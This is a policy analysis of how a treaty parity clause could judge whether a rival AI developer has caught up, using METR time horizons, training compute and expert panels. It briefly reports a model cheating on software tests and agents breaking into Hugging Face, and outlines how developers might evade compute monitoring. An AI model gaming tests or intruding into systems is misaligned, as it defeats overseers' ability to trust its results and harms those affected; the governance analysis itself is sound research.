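Any actual set of tasks has a longest one, even though the scale itself may have no maximum. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* counts five tasks of 16 hours or more. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had already called the set "nearly saturated" in its February progress report.

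Because so few tasks are too hard for the best models, results on easy tasks can distort the estimate. In March, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, and its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and crossed 50 percent sooner. If horizons double every four months, a drop of that size could reduce a leader's measured lead by 1.7 months, even though the leader had made fewer mistakes.

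The choice of tasks has an even larger effect. When METR left out the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, equivalent to about three months of progress. Most of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

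In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its software, which had favoured shallow curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models less. If a correction lowers the leader's horizon by 20 percent and leaves the rival's unchanged, a four-month lag becomes 2.7 months.

Errors in the task lengths can have a similar effect. According to METR, 80 percent of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are the most likely to be overestimated, and the leader's horizon depends most on those tasks. One rough correction for this noise cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The published gap between a leader near the ceiling and a rival well below it is therefore more likely to be too large than too small.

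### The 50 and 80 percent horizons

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and a poor measure of reliability. He adds that at an 80 percent standard, even Mythos Preview has plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks. The 80 percent horizon is therefore attractive when the leader is near the ceiling of what those tasks can measure at 50 percent. It also suits a clause about work that a developer would hand over only to a reliable model.

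The choice of success rate can decide whether two models count as equal. Suppose two models both have a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other a slope of 1. Their 80 percent horizons are then 1.2 and 3 hours, which puts them more than five months apart by that measure.

However, METR calculates the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons from the same two numbers, so the 80 percent horizon is not an independent measurement. METR found that other reasonable curves could lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the best of the alternatives it tried at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting.

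A common slope would suit a parity clause. Both horizons would then give the same ratio between leader and rival, so the parties would not have to choose between them. A common slope would also prevent a model's horizon from shrinking because better results on easy tasks had changed its slope. However, the clause would ignore real differences in reliability. If the parties are worried about reliability, they should compare success rates directly on tasks of a chosen length.

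A much stricter standard is not yet practical. The January note estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

### Software tasks and other work

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the approach to other tasks, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. Parity on METR's tasks is therefore most informative about the ability to automate software and AI research.

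Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs because they need little background knowledge and a computer can check the answers. Naam compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This weakens the claim that the unit has a plain meaning outside the test. A level trigger that treated METR's hours as hours of ordinary work could fire far too early. A ratio would be less affected if the gap between tests and real work was similar for both companies, but the internal figures may not be comparable.

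METR has started to address both the ceiling and the narrow choice of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented on 20 November 2026, reports tests of public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizons of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Sol all come from the older set of tasks, so a drafter should not compare them with results from the new one. The lengths of the new long tasks are also estimates, so the problem of human timing remains.

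Another possible measure is METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI model would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The trial did not depend on a pass mark, since it measured how much each model improved the training speed. But it covered only one project, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

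### Testing depends on access

METR can measure a horizon only if it can run the model, and for an unreleased model that requires the developer's consent. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks from outside Time Horizon 1.1. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR's test of Sol took place under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also receives free computing credits, though no money, from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

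Public release does not guarantee that METR will measure a model either. METR has limited staff and skips some models, and in its latest list Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no time horizon. The last Chinese model it added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. To test an open-weight model, METR needs a provider that runs it correctly and, because most of METR's tasks are private, keeps no data. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

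A clause based on task length therefore has to give the tester access to both sides' models for long enough to complete all the tasks. Neither side should be able to edit or block the result. The clause also needs a rule for when a party refuses access. Under an activating trigger, the tester could treat refusal as parity, so that a rival could not avoid a pause by hiding its model. Under a releasing trigger, that rule would let the leader resume whenever a rival outside the agreement refused access, so the determining body would have to rely on other evidence, such as the rival's public models.

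## Measuring parity by training compute

Benchmarks and time horizons can compare only models that a tester can run. Training compute doesn't have this limitation, because it measures what a developer put into a model. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

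### How to count the operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the utilization, which is the share of that top speed the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilization is 40 percent. The total is

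50,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider might estimate the number of chips from purchase records or the building's power supply, but would have to guess the utilization. At 30 percent utilization, the total training compute would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The parameter method estimates training compute from the model's design. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 26 trillion tokens would also need about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector with both sets of figures can check one against the other, which would make a false report harder to sustain. This check doesn't help with undeclared runs, so Erben and colleagues also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

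The parties also have to agree on which operations count. An earlier paper, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommends counting only pre-training, because otherwise someone would have to measure the model again after every round of fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly contributes to changing the parameters of the finished model, with some exceptions. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Union's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If only pre-training counts, two models with 10^26 FLOP of pre-training each are equal, even if one has had another 10^26 FLOP of later training. Including the later training would put that model ahead by a factor of two.

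### Why it appeals to drafters

A developer has to plan its chips and training time in advance, so it can report how much compute a run will use before the run starts. Erben and colleagues propose notification when the developer commits resources to pre-training. In the example above, that would give the other side at least 90 days' notice of a model that no benchmark could yet measure. A cloud provider could also confirm the compute figure without seeing the model, and the parties would not have to argue about test harnesses or questions.

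Large training runs are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, whereas the finished model can run on only a few. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

Legislators already use training compute to regulate AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime it reviewed relies on training compute.

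### Compute limits in pause proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a set size. It compares several measures that could trigger the system, including FLOP, which gives the size of one run, and FLOPS (operations per second), which gives the speed of a whole cluster. It cites regulatory proposals that set limits of 10^25 FLOP for a run and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the second limit would reach the first in about three days. Inspectors would therefore need to know what a cluster has been doing to enforce a limit on runs, but they could enforce a limit on clusters largely by counting chips.

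Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and share it with one another. Both affect how much of a cluster's theoretical speed a developer can use. But they vary too much and are too complicated to make a clear trigger, so the paper suggests using them only for secondary checks.

The paper rejects capability tests as the main trigger because a test for known dangers can miss unknown ones. It proposes using broad tests to keep the compute limit current, so that an expert panel could lower the limit if a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. The risk of missing unknown dangers is a good reason to base a safety limit on compute. It is a less persuasive reason to use compute in a parity clause, which has to establish whether two developers are level. Testing their models measures that more directly than comparing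 the size of their training runs.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analyses a regime with more parts. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. They would also restrict research that could undermine the threshold. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

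Much of Barnett's paper is about how such a regime could become less effective. Developers might learn to train one large model across many clusters that are each too small to monitor. Governments could then limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size, or have internet providers look for suspicious transfers between them. But lower size limits would mean more intrusive inspections, and a skilled developer might disguise the transfers.

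More efficient training would also force regulators to lower the legal limit on training compute once a dangerous model could be trained below it. Later, such a model might need so little compute that a developer could train it on an unmonitored cluster, or eventually on a single consumer graphics chip. Restrictions on research could delay this, but researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate, and rules for human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett warns that nobody may recognise the point of no return until it has passed.

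Both proposals apply the same fixed limit to everyone. A parity clause could instead use the ratio of the rival's training compute to the leader's. Improvements in training methods would cancel out if both sides trained at the same time with equally efficient methods. But a rival that is catching up usually trains later, and its methods may be better or worse than the leader's.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

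Suppose the leader needed 10^26 FLOP to reach some capability. The table shows how much compute a rival would need a year later at different rates of improvement, and how soon it could reach the same capability with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Improvement in efficiency per year | FLOP needed after one year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
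| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 12 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

The lowest rate is the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith used to calculate catch-up times. It covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this estimate a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, an estimate of 3 times based on prices and Amodei's guess of about 4 times.

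The figure of 6 times comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. It assumes that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of additional compute and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. The researchers estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differed in size but shared a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But each generation had only four models, and the central estimate of this factor was 4, 5 or 20, depending on which generation was used to estimate *k*. The confidence intervals ran from 1 to 50.

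MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the two highest rates. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line implies a 16-fold improvement per year, and an average using the author's own weights implies 60-fold. This approach fits a parity clause best, since it measures how little compute a follower needs to reach a level someone else has already reached. It also includes gains from post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training.

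However, such lines often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month for a year, that fivefold reduction would compound to an absurd 5^12, or about 244 million times. Tuning models to benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. MIRI's author expected a rate of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

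This uncertainty is large enough to reverse a finding of parity. Suppose the leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later the rival trains one with 2 × 10^25. The rival's model falls short of the leader's if efficiency triples in that year, but surpasses it if efficiency improves sixfold.

The efficiency gain from a new method may also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If newer methods also bring larger gains in larger runs, a discovery would help a leader with a large cluster more than a smaller rival, and a clause that applied one efficiency rate to both would overestimate the rival. But the runs in that experiment were billions of times smaller than a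 frontier run.

### Capability that the count misses

Training compute can be a poor guide to capability, even among one developer's models. GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, so a compute clause would probably have ranked it below the older model. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match the performance that had previously required $200 million of pre-training.

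Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. OpenAI was not the only company to depart from the trend. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold each year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was larger but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to bigger runs with GPT-6, so compute may again have become a better guide to capability, but a drafter cannot assume it will remain one.

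Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can greatly change a model's risks without adding training compute. Barnett points out that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a lot of computing power, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. That would help limit the danger, but a comparison based on training compute would still leave out the improvement.

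Distillation from a stronger model makes parity especially hard to measure by training compute. Epoch AI describes an early case in which a small model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, a rival could come close to a 10^26 FLOP model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the rival's own training run would put it far behind the leader. Adding the teacher's run would put it slightly ahead, but would do the same for any small company that trained a weak model on the leader's outputs.

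Theft removes the link between training compute and capability, because a rival that steals a finished model gains its capability without using any training compute. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Stolen methods are even less visible. If methods improve efficiency sixfold a year, a rival one year behind that obtains the leader's methods gains as much as it would from having six times as many chips.

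### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far moves with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a version in which a regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period. Any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute would face extra requirements. The paper also considers thresholds at about a third and a thirtieth of the largest run.

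The main advantage of the one-tenth rule is that it gives the regulator a steady workload. Kumar and Manning predict that 165 models will have passed the fixed EU threshold by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. Under the one-tenth rule, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

However, a threshold of one-tenth is much too low for a parity clause. Kumar and Manning report that training compute has grown by 4 to 5 times a year, so a tenfold gap represents 17 to 20 months of growth. In 2023, 11 models met the one-tenth test and five met the one-third test. Some of these models may have come from the leading developer, but a one-tenth trigger could still fire almost every year.

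Measurement error limits how strict the ratio can be. At the same growth rate, a rival four months behind would use about 60 percent as much compute for its largest run as the leader. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the EU accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error. If both developers' estimates could be wrong by that much, the true ratio could be anywhere from 32 to 111 percent, so the rival might have used more compute than the leader.

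The rule also gives the leader an incentive to manipulate the measured gap. It could delay an activating trigger by running a large but inefficient training job to widen the gap. Under a releasing trigger, it could make its rival appear closer by understating its own largest run.

### Missing figures for closed models

A relative threshold requires an accurate compute figure for the largest training run, and developers often keep that figure secret. If the largest known run is 10^26 FLOP but the leader has secretly completed one of 5 × 10^26, a rival at 5 × 10^25 will appear to have half the leader's compute when it actually has a tenth. Kumar and Manning relied on a public database compiled by Epoch AI and left out 2024 because the records were probably incomplete. Erben and colleagues found that, among the developers of reasoning models they discuss, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information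 about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

The only public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026 appears to be an outsider's guess. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, "probably" for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for GPT-5.5. Because it is unclear which company's model the figure describes, it cannot show whether the two companies are at parity.

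Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) announced estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. These could help a determining body work out the largest training run a company could carry out in a given time. They don't show how large its actual runs were, because the company also uses that capacity to serve customers and do research. A clause that relies on training compute therefore has to require companies to disclose how much they used and to give inspectors access to the supporting records.

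### Using compute as a warning

Training compute works better as a prompt for closer testing than as the trigger itself. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, because efficiency gains make it hard to track a fixed level of capability with compute. Under a parity clause, the rival would report any planned training run above an agreed size. The tester could then arrange access during training and compare the finished model with the leader's.

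The warning level should assume that training efficiency improves quickly, because a false warning leads only to a round of testing. If the leader's model took 10^26 FLOP to train a year ago, the 20-fold yearly improvement MIRI expects would put the warning level at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A 3-fold improvement would put it at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rival with efficient methods could catch up without reaching that level. The lower level would cover many more training runs, so the parties could limit testing to the strongest model on each side.

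The clause should also let a strong benchmark result or evidence of large-scale distillation start a test, because a rival that distils or steals the leader's model may never begin a large training run. If the rival refuses to have its models tested, its compute may be among the few things outsiders can estimate. A large run would then suggest that the rival might be close to the leader, but a small one would not show that it was behind.

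Once a pause begins, inspectors can also use compute to check whether the parties have stopped training, since a cluster of 50,000 chips is easier to check than the capability of an unreleased model. But a cap on compute doesn't stop capability from rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with 0.55 at the frontier's usual pace. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the discovery of such methods. Two countries could therefore obey the same cap while one gained on the other, so the tester would have to keep measuring both sides' models during the pause.

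## Deciding parity by expert judgment

When benchmark scores, task lengths and training compute conflict, someone has to decide whether the rival has caught up. A clause can assign that decision to a determining body, which is a person or panel with authority to declare that the trigger's condition holds. The body can use every measure described so far and decide how much to trust each one.

### What experts can add to a measurement

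Published evidence conflicts over whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. If Anthropic is right, a rival that keeps to the old trend is falling behind. The two findings come from different tests, so averaging them would not help. Experts could identify which tests produce the faster trend and check how the rival's models perform on them.

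Experts can also discount a score that a model got by cheating. When cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon unreliable, METR's staff relied on other evidence. A clause tied to the test result alone would not have allowed this.

Some capabilities do not show up in the chosen measure at all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

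Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of e^(−400). If one model splits the passage into 200 tokens, its perplexity is e^(400/200), or about 7.4. If the other splits it into 250, its perplexity is e^(400/250), or about 5. The second model looks better only because it uses shorter tokens.

Testers can correct for that, but perplexity has other problems. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A rival could therefore catch up by improving its model's reasoning without changing its perplexity. An expert panel could count that improvement. OpenAI expects that applying shared standards will take some judgment.

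### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known attempt to make a contract depend on this kind of judgment is the AGI clause in Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI. The clause tied valuable rights to a level of capability that no single test measures, though it did not compare two rivals or require anyone to pause. The companies changed it several times.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starts with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work but specifies no test for it.

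According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI as soon as possible, to regain control of its intellectual property, while Microsoft had a reason to slow the process down.

Willison relays a December 2024 report by The Information that, under the companies' later agreement of 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made an early declaration harder, because an impressive demonstration would not be enough. But deciding whether a system "could" generate $100 billion still requires a forecast, and profit depends on prices and competition as well as capability. A parity clause that used this test would miss a rival that matched the leader's capabilities but gave its models away.

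OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that, under its revised agreement with Microsoft, an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. The agreement also reduced what depended on the panel's decision. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest, and its rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if AGI came first.

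The announced procedure took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it, and limited the damage if the expert panel got it wrong. However, the companies did not announce who would choose the experts, what the experts could see, how they would vote or how long they could take. The procedure also began only when OpenAI made a declaration. In a parity clause, that would let a leader block an activating trigger by never asking for a ruling. Either party or the tester should be able to ask for one, and the panel should also review the question on fixed dates.

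In February 2026, the companies still said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison reads it as the end of the clause. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* relays an Axios report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

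At the same briefing, which launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman welcomed his audience to the AGI era and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and the panel's agreement would have ended the revenue share, but by September no payment depended on whether AGI had arrived.

| Version | How to tell that AGI has arrived | What it solved | What it left open |
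|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's definition | Kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence | No test |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Gave the parties a number | A forecast of profit, not a measure of capability |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, and independent experts verify | Ended OpenAI's sole control and added final dates | No published rules for the panel |
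| April 2026 | Not needed for payments | Replaced the verdict with a date and a cap | Nothing about capability |

Microsoft and OpenAI could settle a dispute about money by choosing a date. A pause clause cannot rely on a date alone, because the date would arrive whether the rival had caught up or fallen further behind. But a drafter could still include a final date, so that neither side would be bound indefinitely if the panel failed to rule.

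### The question and the standard of proof

Experts can disagree widely even when they share a written definition. The AI Futures Project defines an "Automated Coder" as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its team members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and each member is very uncertain. These forecasters work together, so a panel with members from rival countries might disagree more.

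Part of that spread comes from different views about how fast AI will improve. A panel on parity would not have to predict this, because it would be asked about a date that has already passed. Its members could still disagree, as Anthropic's difficulty in applying its research thresholds to its own models shows.

The members need a specific question, such as "On 1 March, could the rival's best model, released or not, complete at least nine-tenths as much of the listed work as the leader's best model, at the same cost?" If they were asked only whether the rival had caught up, one member might think about programming and another about commercial success. The parties would attach the list of work when they signed the clause. The list could include work without an answer key, such as choosing which experiments to run, because the members could judge the results.

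The panel could also rule on several narrow claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar method for safety assessments, in which outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. In a parity dispute, the party that wants its duty changed could claim, for example, that the rival's model matches the leader's at finding security flaws, and the panel would rule on that claim alone.

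IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could also help people agree in advance. Someone who expects humans to keep doing most AI research can accept a rule that applies only if AI automates that research, because they think the rule will never take effect. Similarly, a government that is sure its rival is years behind gives up little by agreeing to an activating trigger.

The clause also has to specify how sure the panel must be that parity has been reached. A bar of 50 percent means that parity must be more likely than not. A higher bar keeps existing duties in force for longer, delaying the pause under an activating trigger and the leader's release under a releasing trigger. The clause also needs a rule for an estimate of exactly 50 percent, and the simplest is that nothing changes.

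### Choosing the members

AI companies currently choose who assesses them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that experts think this threatens the evaluators' independence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each assessor and choose which OpenAI staff the assessors may speak to. A panel that decides whether a company must stop work should not depend on that company's approval.

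Existing rules on conflicts of interest are a better model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they assess, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also excludes reviewers with family or romantic ties to Anthropic staff.

Assessors can have conflicts of interest beyond shares and family ties. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that a party might later buy or hire has a reason to please it, so the clause should impose a waiting period before a member can work for either side. Members may also have strong views on whether to pause. An expert who wants a pause may be too quick to find parity under an activating trigger and too slow under a releasing one. Requiring members to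 disclose such views is more practical than excluding everyone who holds them, since most people who know the subject have an opinion.

The AI Futures Project proposes that outside experts estimate how dangerous each company's work is, but it expects companies to lobby even well-chosen experts and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could resist this pressure. A poor version of the system could also displace rules that are harder to game. These warnings concern estimates of risk, but a company would have the same reason to lobby a panel judging parity if the panel's ruling could stop its training runs.

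A government could also misuse a panel by pressuring assessors to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power applies to every frontier company equally. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody could prove the assessors' judgment was biased. If an official bribes an inspector to ignore a forbidden use of chips, however, the records may show what the chips did. Under a releasing trigger, a government could keep a disliked company paused by pressing the panel to find the company's rival still behind.

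To reduce these risks, each side could name two members of the panel, and those four could choose a fifth. Members could serve fixed terms and keep their seats regardless of how they ruled. The clause would need to name a neutral body to appoint the fifth member if the four could not agree. The AI Futures Project expects agreeing on auditors to be harder for the United States and China together than for the American government alone. The two countries should therefore appoint the panel when they sign, before either knows who is ahead.

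### Access to both sides

According to CNA, six employees of the evaluator METR have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. A team with this access could examine unreleased models and how staff use them, which would help a panel judge capabilities that no benchmark covers.

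Documents can also inform expert judgment. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the company's February 2026 risk report that included five passages withheld from the public.

All of this shows how capable one company is, but a finding of parity needs equally good evidence about the other. METR does not have that even for Anthropic and OpenAI, although it works inside both. OpenAI limited the first phase of METR's assessment to misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, but it is not measuring how OpenAI's best model compares with Anthropic's. Zvi adds that OpenAI's assessors have no access to the company's internal Slack messages.

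The gap is wider for Chinese developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models as "Partnership" and those of DeepSeek and Qwen models as "No company involvement". A panel that relied on these assessments would compare Anthropic's unreleased models with DeepSeek's public ones, which would exaggerate Anthropic's lead.

A parity clause should give the panel the same access to both sides, including each side's best model, the raw reasoning that model produces during tests, its training records and interviews with staff. If one side refuses part of this, the panel should leave out the same material from the other side or widen the range of its estimate for the refusing side's capability. It should not assume that the refusing side is weaker because evidence is missing.

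Equal access creates a security problem, because members named by the rival would see the leader's methods. Separate teams could work inside each company, run the same tests and send the panel only the results. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI auditors could help with confidential material, since an operator can wipe their memories afterwards. But after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that these AI analysts often left out key details, or were wrong or overconfident. For now, a panel could use AI to search records, but people should check whatever the ruling depends on.

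### How the voting rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts study the same evidence and put the probability of parity at 30, 45, 55, 60 and 90 percent. The clause requires a probability above 50 percent.

Under majority rule, the panel finds parity because three of its five members are above the 50 percent threshold. A rule based on the mean gives the same result, since the mean is 280/5 = 56 percent. Under a unanimity rule, the panel does not find parity, because two members are below 50 percent.

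The majority and the mean can also give different results. If the most confident expert had said 55 instead of 90, the mean would have been 49 percent and the panel would not have found parity, though three members would still have been above the bar. An expert can exploit the mean's sensitivity to a single estimate. With the 90 unchanged, if the expert at 30 percent reports 0 to lower the mean, it falls to exactly 50 percent and no longer clears the bar.

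| Rule | Honest estimates | Most confident expert says 55 | Least confident expert says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of members above 50% | Parity | Parity | Parity |
| Mean above 50% | Parity (56%) | No parity (49%) | No parity (50%) |
| Every member above 50% | No parity | No parity | No parity |

The AI Futures Project's proposal for risk assessments uses a weighted average, with the same weights for every company. Weights let the panel rely more on members with a good record, but they can also determine the result. If the expert at 30 percent counted three times and the others once, the mean would fall to 340/7, or about 49 percent. The parties should therefore fix any weights before the experts give their estimates.

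Unanimity suits neither kind of trigger well, because any one member could prevent a pause under an activating trigger or keep the leader from resuming under a releasing one. The AI Futures Project also warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached a milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

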